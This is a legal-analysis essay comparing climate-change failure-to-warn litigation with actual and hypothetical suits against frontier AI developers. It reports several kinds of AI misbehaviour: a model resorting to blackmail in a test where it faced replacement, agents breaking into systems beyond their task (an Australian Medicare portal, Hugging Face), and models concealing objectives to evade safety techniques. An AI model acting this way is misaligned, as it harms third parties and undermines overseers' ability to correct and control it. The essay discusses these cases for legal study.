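The effect of a Clean Air Act ruling depends on how broadly the justices write it. They could hold that the Act bars any award for damage from out-of-state emissions, whatever the company did wrong. That would end nearly every failure-to-warn claim for the cost of a sea wall or a burned building, and leave at most small claims over emissions within the plaintiff's own state. A narrower opinion could reject Boulder's complaints about the amount of fuel the companies produced and sold, but leave open suits like Honolulu's.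 Congress could change either result by amending the Act. In September 2026, some Republicans introduced bills to protect fossil-fuel companies from these suits.

A constitutional ruling would be harder to undo, and its reasoning could extend to other harms that cross every state line, possibly including harms from AI. But it would probably not block a suit like the one Massachusetts brought against ExxonMobil, because the question before the justices concerns relief for injuries from climate change, and Massachusetts is not seeking that relief.

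If the justices affirm, the trial-court dismissals that rested on federal law would lose their main legal basis. Plaintiffs would still need a valid claim under their own state's law, and an affirmance would not create a duty to warn. Baltimore's suit would remain dismissed because it also failed under state law.

A tie would have the same effect for Boulder but would set no precedent, just as the tie over standing in *American Electric Power* set none. The companies could raise the question again in another case, perhaps after a verdict in Honolulu. ConocoPhillips is a defendant there, so unless Alito sells his stock in the company, only eight justices might again decide the question.

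## 2023 to 2026: what frontier AI companies have said and withheld about risk

Exxon's executives read forecasts of dangerous warming in internal papers that the public did not see until 2015. But the heads of the leading AI companies have said publicly and repeatedly that their technology might kill everyone. Anyone suing them after a disaster could easily show that they had foreseen one, but would find it harder to show that they had hidden anything. The best evidence of concealment so far concerns particular incidents.

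### Open warnings

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but no executive from Meta.

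The companies then published safety frameworks. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company lists capabilities it would consider dangerous, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards it intends to use if a model reaches those capabilities.

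The companies also publish system cards for most major models, describing how the models behaved in tests. Anthropic reported in its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 that the model had often resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario where engineers planned to replace it.

Anthropic also publishes separate reports on catastrophic risk. An early one is about 100 pages long, including an appendix that Anthropic redacted. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed an internal model that seemed more powerful than its best public one, which it did not plan to release.

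On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic warned that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy.

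In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic described its models as getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic said its ability to measure how well aligned the models are "may decline as a result", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

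Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In one case the model accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

### What the staff believe

A company can warn in mild terms while its people privately expect much worse. Supran and Oreskes looked for this kind of gap at ExxonMobil.

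In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), two colleagues who stayed at the company publicly backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that employees' concern increased with seniority.

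These views are alarming, but they are close to what Amodei, the company's leader, says in public. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Coxon made a different complaint about OpenAI, that its staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People who do not believe in a danger can hardly be concealing it, though they may be careless about it.

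Estimates like Hubinger's are also a weaker kind of knowledge than Exxon had. Exxon's scientists predicted warming in degrees, and researchers could later check how accurate they were. Nobody has data on how often superintelligent AI causes extinction. Outsiders had also reached similar numbers. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe. A test result that only the company had seen would be more useful to a plaintiff.

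### The June 2024 letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies had substantial non-public information about what their systems could do, how well the safeguards worked and how likely various harms were. They said the companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public.

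The signatories said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts. Much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk;
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body;
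- let staff criticise the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

Six of the letter's thirteen signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The month before, journalists had revealed that OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company released most former staff from the promises. In reply to the letter, it said it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

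The letter is good evidence that the companies could have concealed risks, but its signatories did not identify a particular danger that a company had concealed. Staff now seem to speak more freely. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI developers signed another letter, this time requesting tools that would make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI development.

### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

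The clearest case of delay is OpenAI's. In June 2026, one of its internal agents, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out day by day, show what happened next.

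| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | The agent breaches the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws |
| September 11 | Staff at the agency responsible for Medicare see the email |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw |

OpenAI took 84 days to tell the government. For up to 55 of those days, it apparently had not noticed the breach. It discovered the breach while reviewing old test and training runs, after a separate incident in July in which a model attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI could not report a breach it had not noticed, although the Australians could fairly ask why nobody had been watching. The remaining 29 days are harder to excuse, because the agency could have been fixing the flaw during that time.

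OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*, 2026). His own officials were also slow, and his office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

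Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The company deserves some credit for publishing them, though the public often learned of them months later.

A delay of weeks is far shorter than the decades alleged in the oil complaints. OpenAI could also identify and email the single victim, so a claim would not depend on a duty to warn the whole world. But the episode shows that a company can warn loudly about AI in general while being slow to report what its own system has done.

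### The survey of expectations

Anthropic has also published evidence that its staff and the public expect different futures. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) polled both groups in August 2026 for *The AI expectations gap*. They asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

| Answer | US adults | Anthropic staff |
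|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80 percent of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of my working time AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| AI cuts a task that suits it to a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

These questions are about what AI will be able to do, so the answers are not an AI version of "Exxon knew", though a plaintiff's lawyer might present them that way. How much progress someone expects doesn't determine how dangerous they think AI is. Someone can expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and think it perfectly safe. The two groups also had similar views of what AI can do today, where secret knowledge would be most likely to show. The staff's higher expectations may come from using AI at work. Anthropic also published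 the results itself.

The survey could still matter in court if AI companies argue that their public warnings have made the danger obvious. If most people do not expect AI to become very capable by 2030, the dangers of very capable AI are probably not obvious to them.

### Reassuring words and lobbying

The oil companies' worst documents look bad because they contradict the companies' advertisements. AI companies have published nothing quite like Mobil's advertisements casting doubt on climate science, but their record on risk is not entirely consistent.

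In September 2022, eight months before Altman signed the extinction statement, OpenAI sent European officials a paper about the EU's planned AI Act. In the paper, which Time magazine reported on the following June, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then one of its main models, was not a high-risk system by itself. In the draft law, "high risk" covered uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and OpenAI acknowledged that people could use GPT-3 this way. The paper therefore shows that OpenAI sought lighter regulation of its product, but it is little evidence of whether the company believed AI could cause a catastrophe.

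In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and let the state sue them over mass harm. The company said Congress should set the rules because a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Oil companies make a similar argument against local climate suits. A person can sincerely fear AI and still oppose a particular bill, and the First Amendment would probably protect the lobbying.

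*Mikhail Samin's Shortform* alleges that Anthropic talks about existential risk in public but largely stops doing so when it meets government officials. Samin provides no documents to support this, but a court could test the allegation by ordering the company to produce its records.

The advertising is mostly cheerful. In its first Super Bowl commercial, in February 2025, OpenAI presented ChatGPT as the latest in a line of inventions that began with fire. It did not mention risk or claim that the product was safe. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have come closer to reassurance by suggesting that safety and capability need not conflict, because more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better. In its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledged that capabilities may "advance more rapidly" than its safety measures. Both statements could be true, but a customer who heard only the executives'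 claim would feel safer than one who heard both.

CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks. Plaintiffs would want to use this remark more than any other, but its value as evidence would depend on which companies and which statements he meant.

The AI record may also look better now than it will later. Exxon's record on climate looked fairly good until governments started discussing limits on emissions. AI companies are only now facing serious regulation, and few of their internal documents about risk are public.

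### Whether a general warning is adequate

Before accepting a warning as a defence, courts usually ask whether it was specific enough, whether it reached the people who needed it, and whether those people were likely to notice it.

In *Borel*, the asbestos case, one manufacturer eventually warned on its packages that breathing a lot of the dust over a long time "may be harmful". The appeals judges thought this gave workers no idea that the dust could kill them. The 2023 statement makes the danger sound about as grave as possible, but a hospital deciding whether to let an AI agent use its computers could not learn from it which systems are dangerous or what precautions to take. A warning such as "This agent may break into other organisations' systems while doing routine research" would be much more useful.

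A commentary in Fortune (2026) similarly complained that Coxon should have given more information and evidence in his message. A friend had asked the writer what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". Some of Amodei's warnings are more precise. In September 2026 he said that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. That gives governments something to prepare for, but a small business still would not know what to change.

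The warnings also reach some audiences much better than others. Anthropic wrote its prospectus for investors, and a company includes risk factors partly to protect itself if shareholders sue. Even investors may not care much about the gravest risks. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, said he worried far less about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures. Ordinary users are unlikely to read the prospectus. The notice they have long seen below ChatGPT's text box is about mistakes and advises them to check important information.

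Most people whom an AI catastrophe would hurt are not investors or customers in any relevant sense, and they could do little with a warning except vote. The most important audience for warnings meant to protect them is government, which can test models, require safeguards or stop a release. Officials have heard that AI might be catastrophic. To act, they would need to know which model failed which test, early enough to intervene.

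The companies' leaders have warned about risk prominently. Amodei told a national television audience that the speed of progress was a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026)). The warning in Anthropic's prospectus is less prominent. Its risk factors run to almost 70,000 words, more than four times as many as Meta used when it went public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and played down the danger "quite a lot".

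Many people also do not believe the warnings. Goedecke writes in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that after Coxon resigned, some readers took the talk of extinction for a campaign to promote regulation or raise share prices. The warnings are harder to believe because the companies keep selling the product. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that their most common fears about AI were job losses (64 percent) and people becoming dependent on it for thinking (56 percent).

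A general warning would probably defeat a claim that a company had hidden the possibility of catastrophe, but it should not excuse silence about a specific danger the company has found in its own model. Similarly, a cigarette company could not defend a misleading "light" label by pointing out that everyone knows smoking kills.

### The oil and AI records compared

| | Oil companies | Frontier AI companies |
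|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Forecasts of warming from the late 1970s, many of which proved accurate | Test results and incidents involving their own models; estimates of extinction risk that nobody can check |
| Public statements | Scientific papers that mostly accepted human-caused warming | Open warnings of catastrophe since 2023, though mostly general ones |
| Contrary statements | Years of advertorials casting doubt on the science | Cheerful advertising, some reassurance and lobbying against some safety rules, but no known campaign to deny the danger |
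| Internal documents available | Many, from several companies and their trade association, mostly since 2015 | Few about risk, apart from what the companies publish and what governments release |

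## 2024 to 2026: warning suits against AI companies, from single victims to the whole public

Lawsuits may reveal more of what AI companies wrote privately about risk, because a plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss can usually demand the defendant's records. The best-known early suits concerned teenagers who died after long conversations with a chatbot. Each suit had a known victim, a chat log and a company that ran the chatbot. By November 2026, nonprofits were suing five developers over a danger to everyone alive, and they had much less precedent to rely on.

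### Users who died

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations on Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that the company knew the app could harm children, partly by making them emotionally dependent on it, but warned neither the children nor their parents. The app did remind users that everything the characters said was made up, but that reminder gave parents no information about dependence.

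In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* continue. She had to decide whether an app is a product, since strict liability covers only products and courts have usually refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), for example, the Ninth Circuit ruled against two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after trusting an encyclopedia. Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The company also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

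The failure-to-warn claims also went forward. Florida law helped Garcia because a company whose conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" generally owes a duty of care to the people inside it. Maryland courts, by contrast, treat foreseeable harm as only one factor in deciding whether a duty exists. A future plaintiff might argue that a frontier model's zone of risk covers the whole public, but Garcia's case involved one user, so Judge Conway did not need to decide how far the zone extends.

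Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. As a result, no jury considered the missing warning, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they claim failure to warn under both negligence and strict liability, arguing that OpenAI should have warned families that the chatbot could foster dependence and that its safeguards could fail.

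On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A parent could use a warning that specific, though the Raines would still have to prove that OpenAI knew of the problem before their son died. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing the death and argued that he had misused the product and broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

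Proving what a warning would have changed is much easier here than in a climate case, which requires estimating how billions of people would have behaved. In a suit like this, a jury can hear two parents testify about whether they would have let their son use the product, and decide whether to believe them.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". If those warnings exist in writing, they could resemble the Exxon memos more closely than anything OpenAI has published about extinction, because they would concern a known defect in a product already on sale.

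In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count a dozen earlier California complaints by the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners, plus four new ones that October. California's courts are handling many of them in one coordinated proceeding.

### People harmed by a user

In August 2025, a ChatGPT user killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old in Connecticut, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. Like *Gourdine*, the Maryland insulin case, the suit involves a seller, a user and a third party who died.

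An on-screen notice would probably not have saved Adams, since her son was unlikely to heed it in his state. To warn Adams herself, OpenAI would have had to notice what her son was writing and tell someone. California law sometimes requires therapists to do this. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a particular young woman, and later killed her. The state's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an intended victim.

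Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court refused to extend the duty to warn. A county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The judges held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because the threat did not identify a victim. The ruling is therefore a problem for anyone who claims that an AI company should have warned the public at large.

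The mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 falls between these two cases. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account the previous June over violent content. It considered telling the police but decided that the account did not show a credible and imminent plan. Victims' families have since sued. They can argue that OpenAI knew who the dangerous person was and could have warned the police with one phone call, even if nobody could have named the victims in advance. *Thompson* is a precedent against them in California, but that court was partly protecting public programmes for rehabilitating offenders, a concern that does not apply to a software company. Judges may still worry that a broad duty would push AI companies to report huge numbers of private conversations.

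The answer would also matter if a user made a biological weapon with a chatbot's help.

### What the states allege

A state can enforce its consumer-protection law without identifying an injured person. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, and Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI that June. Florida is suing under its deceptive-practices statute and for public nuisance, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable.

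Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, each in its own courts. They used the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it was not. They allege that ChatGPT flatters users to keep them talking, reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and has encouraged people to hurt themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

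Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists a failure to adequately disclose known risks among the alleged violations. This claim is close to failure to warn but does not require proving a duty. OpenAI replied that it had built in parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users, and that it would work with states on industry-wide rules.

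Most of these are ordinary consumer claims, but a few concern much wider risks, including the one in the headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states cite OpenAI's admissions about the attack on Hugging Face, and Iowa brings a separate count over how the company tests autonomous agents. The states also accuse OpenAI of breaking a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Bernard and Hendrix list that pledge among the measures that allegedly created a façade of safety.

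The claim about the pledge is perhaps the closest in these suits to a deception claim about society-wide risk. Its weakness, which New York City's climate case exposed, is that a promise about research may count as promoting the company instead of its product, like the oil companies' advertisements about clean energy. OpenAI could also argue that hardly anyone subscribed to ChatGPT because of the pledge.

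Some of the states also want a court to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Judges normally limit an injunction to the wrong a plaintiff has proved, and proof that OpenAI misled consumers about child safety would not obviously justify control over its research.

Florida has asked for something similar before trial. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 28 motion to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and stop the company from misrepresenting its safety. The state's lawyers cite the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, among others. They also argue that the defendants publicly endorsed such limits and asked the government to impose them.

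OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The pause may make an emergency order look less necessary, although OpenAI could end it at any time.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

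The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, is investigating some of the same incidents. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) links to reports that the agency confirmed the inquiry in late September and formally demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14.

This kind of demand works much like a subpoena. The FTC has not found that either company broke the law, and it may close the inquiry without bringing a case. The demands could still matter to private plaintiffs, because the documents, if they ever became public, might show what each company knew about its agents and when. The AI record so far lacks that information.

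### The nonprofits' suit to stop more capable models

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general when the state sued oil companies over climate change in 2022. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* reports that after leaving office he also sued OpenAI on behalf of a single user who says ChatGPT harmed her.

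According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on the day of filing. They also want the court to make the companies stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The plaintiffs mainly argue that the companies' practices are unlawful and unfair. A practice is unlawful if it violates some other law, and the plaintiffs cite public nuisance law, alleging that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their computers. To show that a practice is unfair, a plaintiff can often ask the judge to weigh its harm against its benefits.

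They challenge five practices, which Bot Mutiny lists:

- letting AI systems improve themselves in repeated cycles;
- trying to build superintelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental tasks;
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain.

The claim about hacking looks the most conventional, because breaking into computers is already illegal and the plaintiffs can point to actual incidents. But California's main computer-crime statute punishes people who knowingly gain access, and the companies will say that nobody at OpenAI intended its agent to enter an Australian government portal. The claim about superintelligence is the hardest to win, because no law forbids trying to build it.

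### The companies' own words as evidence

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, including a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. It then quotes the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and Meta. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the risk of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and SpaceX's Elon Musk compared AI development to "summoning the demon". For Google, the complaint cites a paper by the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, about harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The plaintiffs say that the defendants are "not wrong" about these dangers.

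Courts generally let a plaintiff use a defendant's own statements against it, so the quotations should be usable, but some are stronger evidence than others. Altman's remark predates OpenAI, and he followed it by saying that great companies would be created in the meantime. In the quoted passage, Mark Zuckerberg only mentioned concerns about misuse and about keeping superintelligence under human control. Anthropic's statement that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe is stronger evidence because the company made it in a securities filing, where a false statement can bring liability.

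The quotations show that the companies foresaw a danger, but they don't show how large it is. The incidents are better evidence that developers sometimes lose control of their systems. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds this part persuasive but objects that the plaintiffs treat incomplete understanding of a system as an inability to control it. People also use drugs and aircraft whose behaviour nobody can predict perfectly. The plaintiffs can answer that regulators test those products before the public uses them, and that the agents in several of these incidents had got past their developers' controls.

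If a court treats a company's public warnings as grounds for shutting down its research, lawyers will advise executives to say less about risk. A company that hides what it knows risks a failure-to-warn or deception claim, but a lawyer may well prefer a lawsuit that might come later to one that a frank interview could prompt now.

### Who may sue

California once let almost anyone sue under this statute on behalf of the public. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the state's Supreme Court allowed an organisation to sue a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to children, although the organisation could not have enforced the underlying criminal law directly. Since voters narrowed the rule in 2004, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the challenged practice. Public prosecutors can still sue without any loss of their own.

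Fear of extinction does not meet that test. The nonprofits instead claim that they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the harms that the companies' models threaten (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' group had spent staff time helping its members respond to an insurer's policy. The court required that the time be spent responding to the policy itself, not preparing for a lawsuit.

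That precedent gives the nonprofits a real chance, though the doctors were dealing with one insurer's policy rather than a whole industry, as these plaintiffs are. The companies will probably argue that an organisation founded to work on AI safety does not divert resources by doing that work. Public Citizen can answer this more easily than the Alliance for Secure AI because it also works on drug prices and trade.

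Filing in state court helps plaintiffs, as it did in the climate suits. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot get standing in federal court simply by spending money to oppose something.

### How the suit compares with the climate complaints

| | Honolulu's climate suit | The nonprofits' AI suit |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's own loss | Damaged roads, drains and parks | Staff time and money diverted to AI |
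| Alleged wrong | Selling fuel while hiding its dangers | Building systems that the companies admit they may not control |
| Use of company statements | Private forecasts contradict the public message | Public warnings are evidence of the danger |
| Request | Money for past and future costs | An order against more capable systems |
| What the company could still do | Sell fuel, with honest warnings | Sell its existing models, but not better ones |

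More disclosure would not satisfy Platkin and the nonprofits, since they accept that the companies have already been frank. Their suit therefore differs from the later climate suits, in which a company can avoid further liability by telling the truth. In this respect it is closer to the 2004 suit in which eight states asked a judge to cap power companies' emissions.

One large advantage of this approach is that the nonprofits do not have to estimate what the world would have done if the companies had been honest, which Justice Gould thought no jury could determine. They are also not seeking damages, which the statute does not offer private plaintiffs, so nobody has to divide damages among five developers.

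But they need to prove a future harm instead of a past one. Judges do sometimes stop a dangerous activity before anyone is hurt. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order closing a chemical-waste site above an abandoned coal mine and requiring its owner to remove the waste. Experts could explain how the ground might sink and let the chemicals escape. The German judges who heard the Peruvian farmer's case also accepted that a threatened harm could be enough, though they thought a 1 percent chance over 30 years was too low. Amodei's figure is far higher, but the German court's experts could study a specific lake and mountainside.

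### What no court has decided

As of November 13, no judge had ruled on any part of the nonprofits' suit, and no company had filed a response. Meta declined to comment to Reuters, and the others did not immediately reply.

If a judge accepts that the nonprofits may sue, the order will be hard to write. "More capable" has no agreed measure, and a new model might be better than the old one at programming but worse at something else. The new model might also be safer, in which case the order would keep the more dangerous one in use. The order would not bind developers outside the case, including those in China. California judges can decline to hear an unfair-competition claim that would require them to set complicated economic policy, and the companies will almost certainly ask the court to decline this one.

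AI companies are also being sued over slowing down. AI users in Florida and California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking antitrust law by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. A developer that wants to wait for better safety measures might therefore prefer a court order to an agreement with its rivals.

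The nonprofits are not asking for a warning, so a ruling either way in their suit could leave open whether a frontier AI developer must warn the public about a catastrophic risk. *Garcia* and *Raine* concern warnings to users and their families, and the suits by third-party victims concern particular dangerous people. No American court has yet ruled on whether a developer must warn everyone its models might endanger.

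## How the climate rulings would apply to a diffuse AI harm

A suit testing how the climate rulings apply to a diffuse AI harm might begin with a city's computer-security bill. Suppose, with invented names and numbers throughout, that the bill has risen from $2 million to $8 million a year because strangers keep using AI agents to break into the city's systems. Investigators count 200 intrusions in the past year, most minor. They can identify few of the intruders, who used many different AI models.

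The city sues three developers: Alder, Birch and Cedar. Alder and Birch sell access to models that run on their own servers, while Cedar lets anyone download its model and run it privately. According to the city, all three had test results showing that their models could break into ordinary municipal networks, but published summaries that made the danger sound remote. The city pleads failure to warn and deception, and complains of three kinds of loss:

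- a discrete loss of $3 million from one intrusion, which shut down the payroll system;
- a cumulative loss, the extra $6 million a year that it now spends on security;
- a catastrophic loss that has not happened, in which intruders cut off the water supply.

Applying the climate rulings to this suit is guesswork because they were not about AI, though some of the guesses are fairly likely to be right.

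### Whether the developers owed a warning

In Hawaii, the city would probably get past a motion to dismiss, at least on its deception claim. The state's Supreme Court treated the oil companies' marketing as the wrongful conduct, and misleading safety summaries are similar. The failure-to-warn claim is less certain, because the oil companies did not dispute the duty to warn in their appeal and the AI developers would. The city could cite *McKenzie v. Hawaii Permanente Medical Group* (2002), in which the same court held that a doctor can owe other people on the road a duty to warn a patient about driving on a new drug. Like the patient, a business that runs AI agents might act more safely if warned, in its case by restricting the agents. The analogy is weaker if the harm came from an extortionist who chose the model for its hacking skills, since a warning would be unlikely to stop him.

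Maryland's judges would probably dismiss the failure-to-warn claims. The city's case is weaker than Baltimore's was in one way, because drivers burned petrol as the sellers intended, while a hacker commits a crime. That brings the suit close to *Valentine*, in which a gun dealer owed the public no duty to keep thieves from taking its handguns. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, covers both models that inflict harm and models that people use to inflict it. That difference could matter a lot in Maryland. If an agent broke into the city's systems by itself while doing routine work, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia, no criminal would be involved and *Valentine* would be a poor precedent, though the developers could still cite *Gourdine*.

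The city might try to avoid the objection about warning "the entire human race" by alleging only a duty to warn the city itself. Booth noted that the Maryland governments had also alleged a duty to warn them, but she did not consider it separately.

In discussing trespass, Booth cited a 1997 case in which a petrol company was not liable for fuel that had seeped from a filling station into neighbouring land, because it had too little control over the fuel after selling it. Cedar could make a similar argument about a model it no longer controls, but Alder and Birch could not, since they can cut off a user at any time. It would be odd, though, if a developer could escape responsibility by giving up the means of stopping an attack.

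Justice Killough's local duty to warn was hard to apply to climate change, but it suits this case much better because warning only one city can keep intruders out of that city's systems. If Alder's logs show someone using its model against the payroll server, Alder can email the city, and city staff can take the server offline. Alder would not have to warn everyone or change how it treats anyone else.

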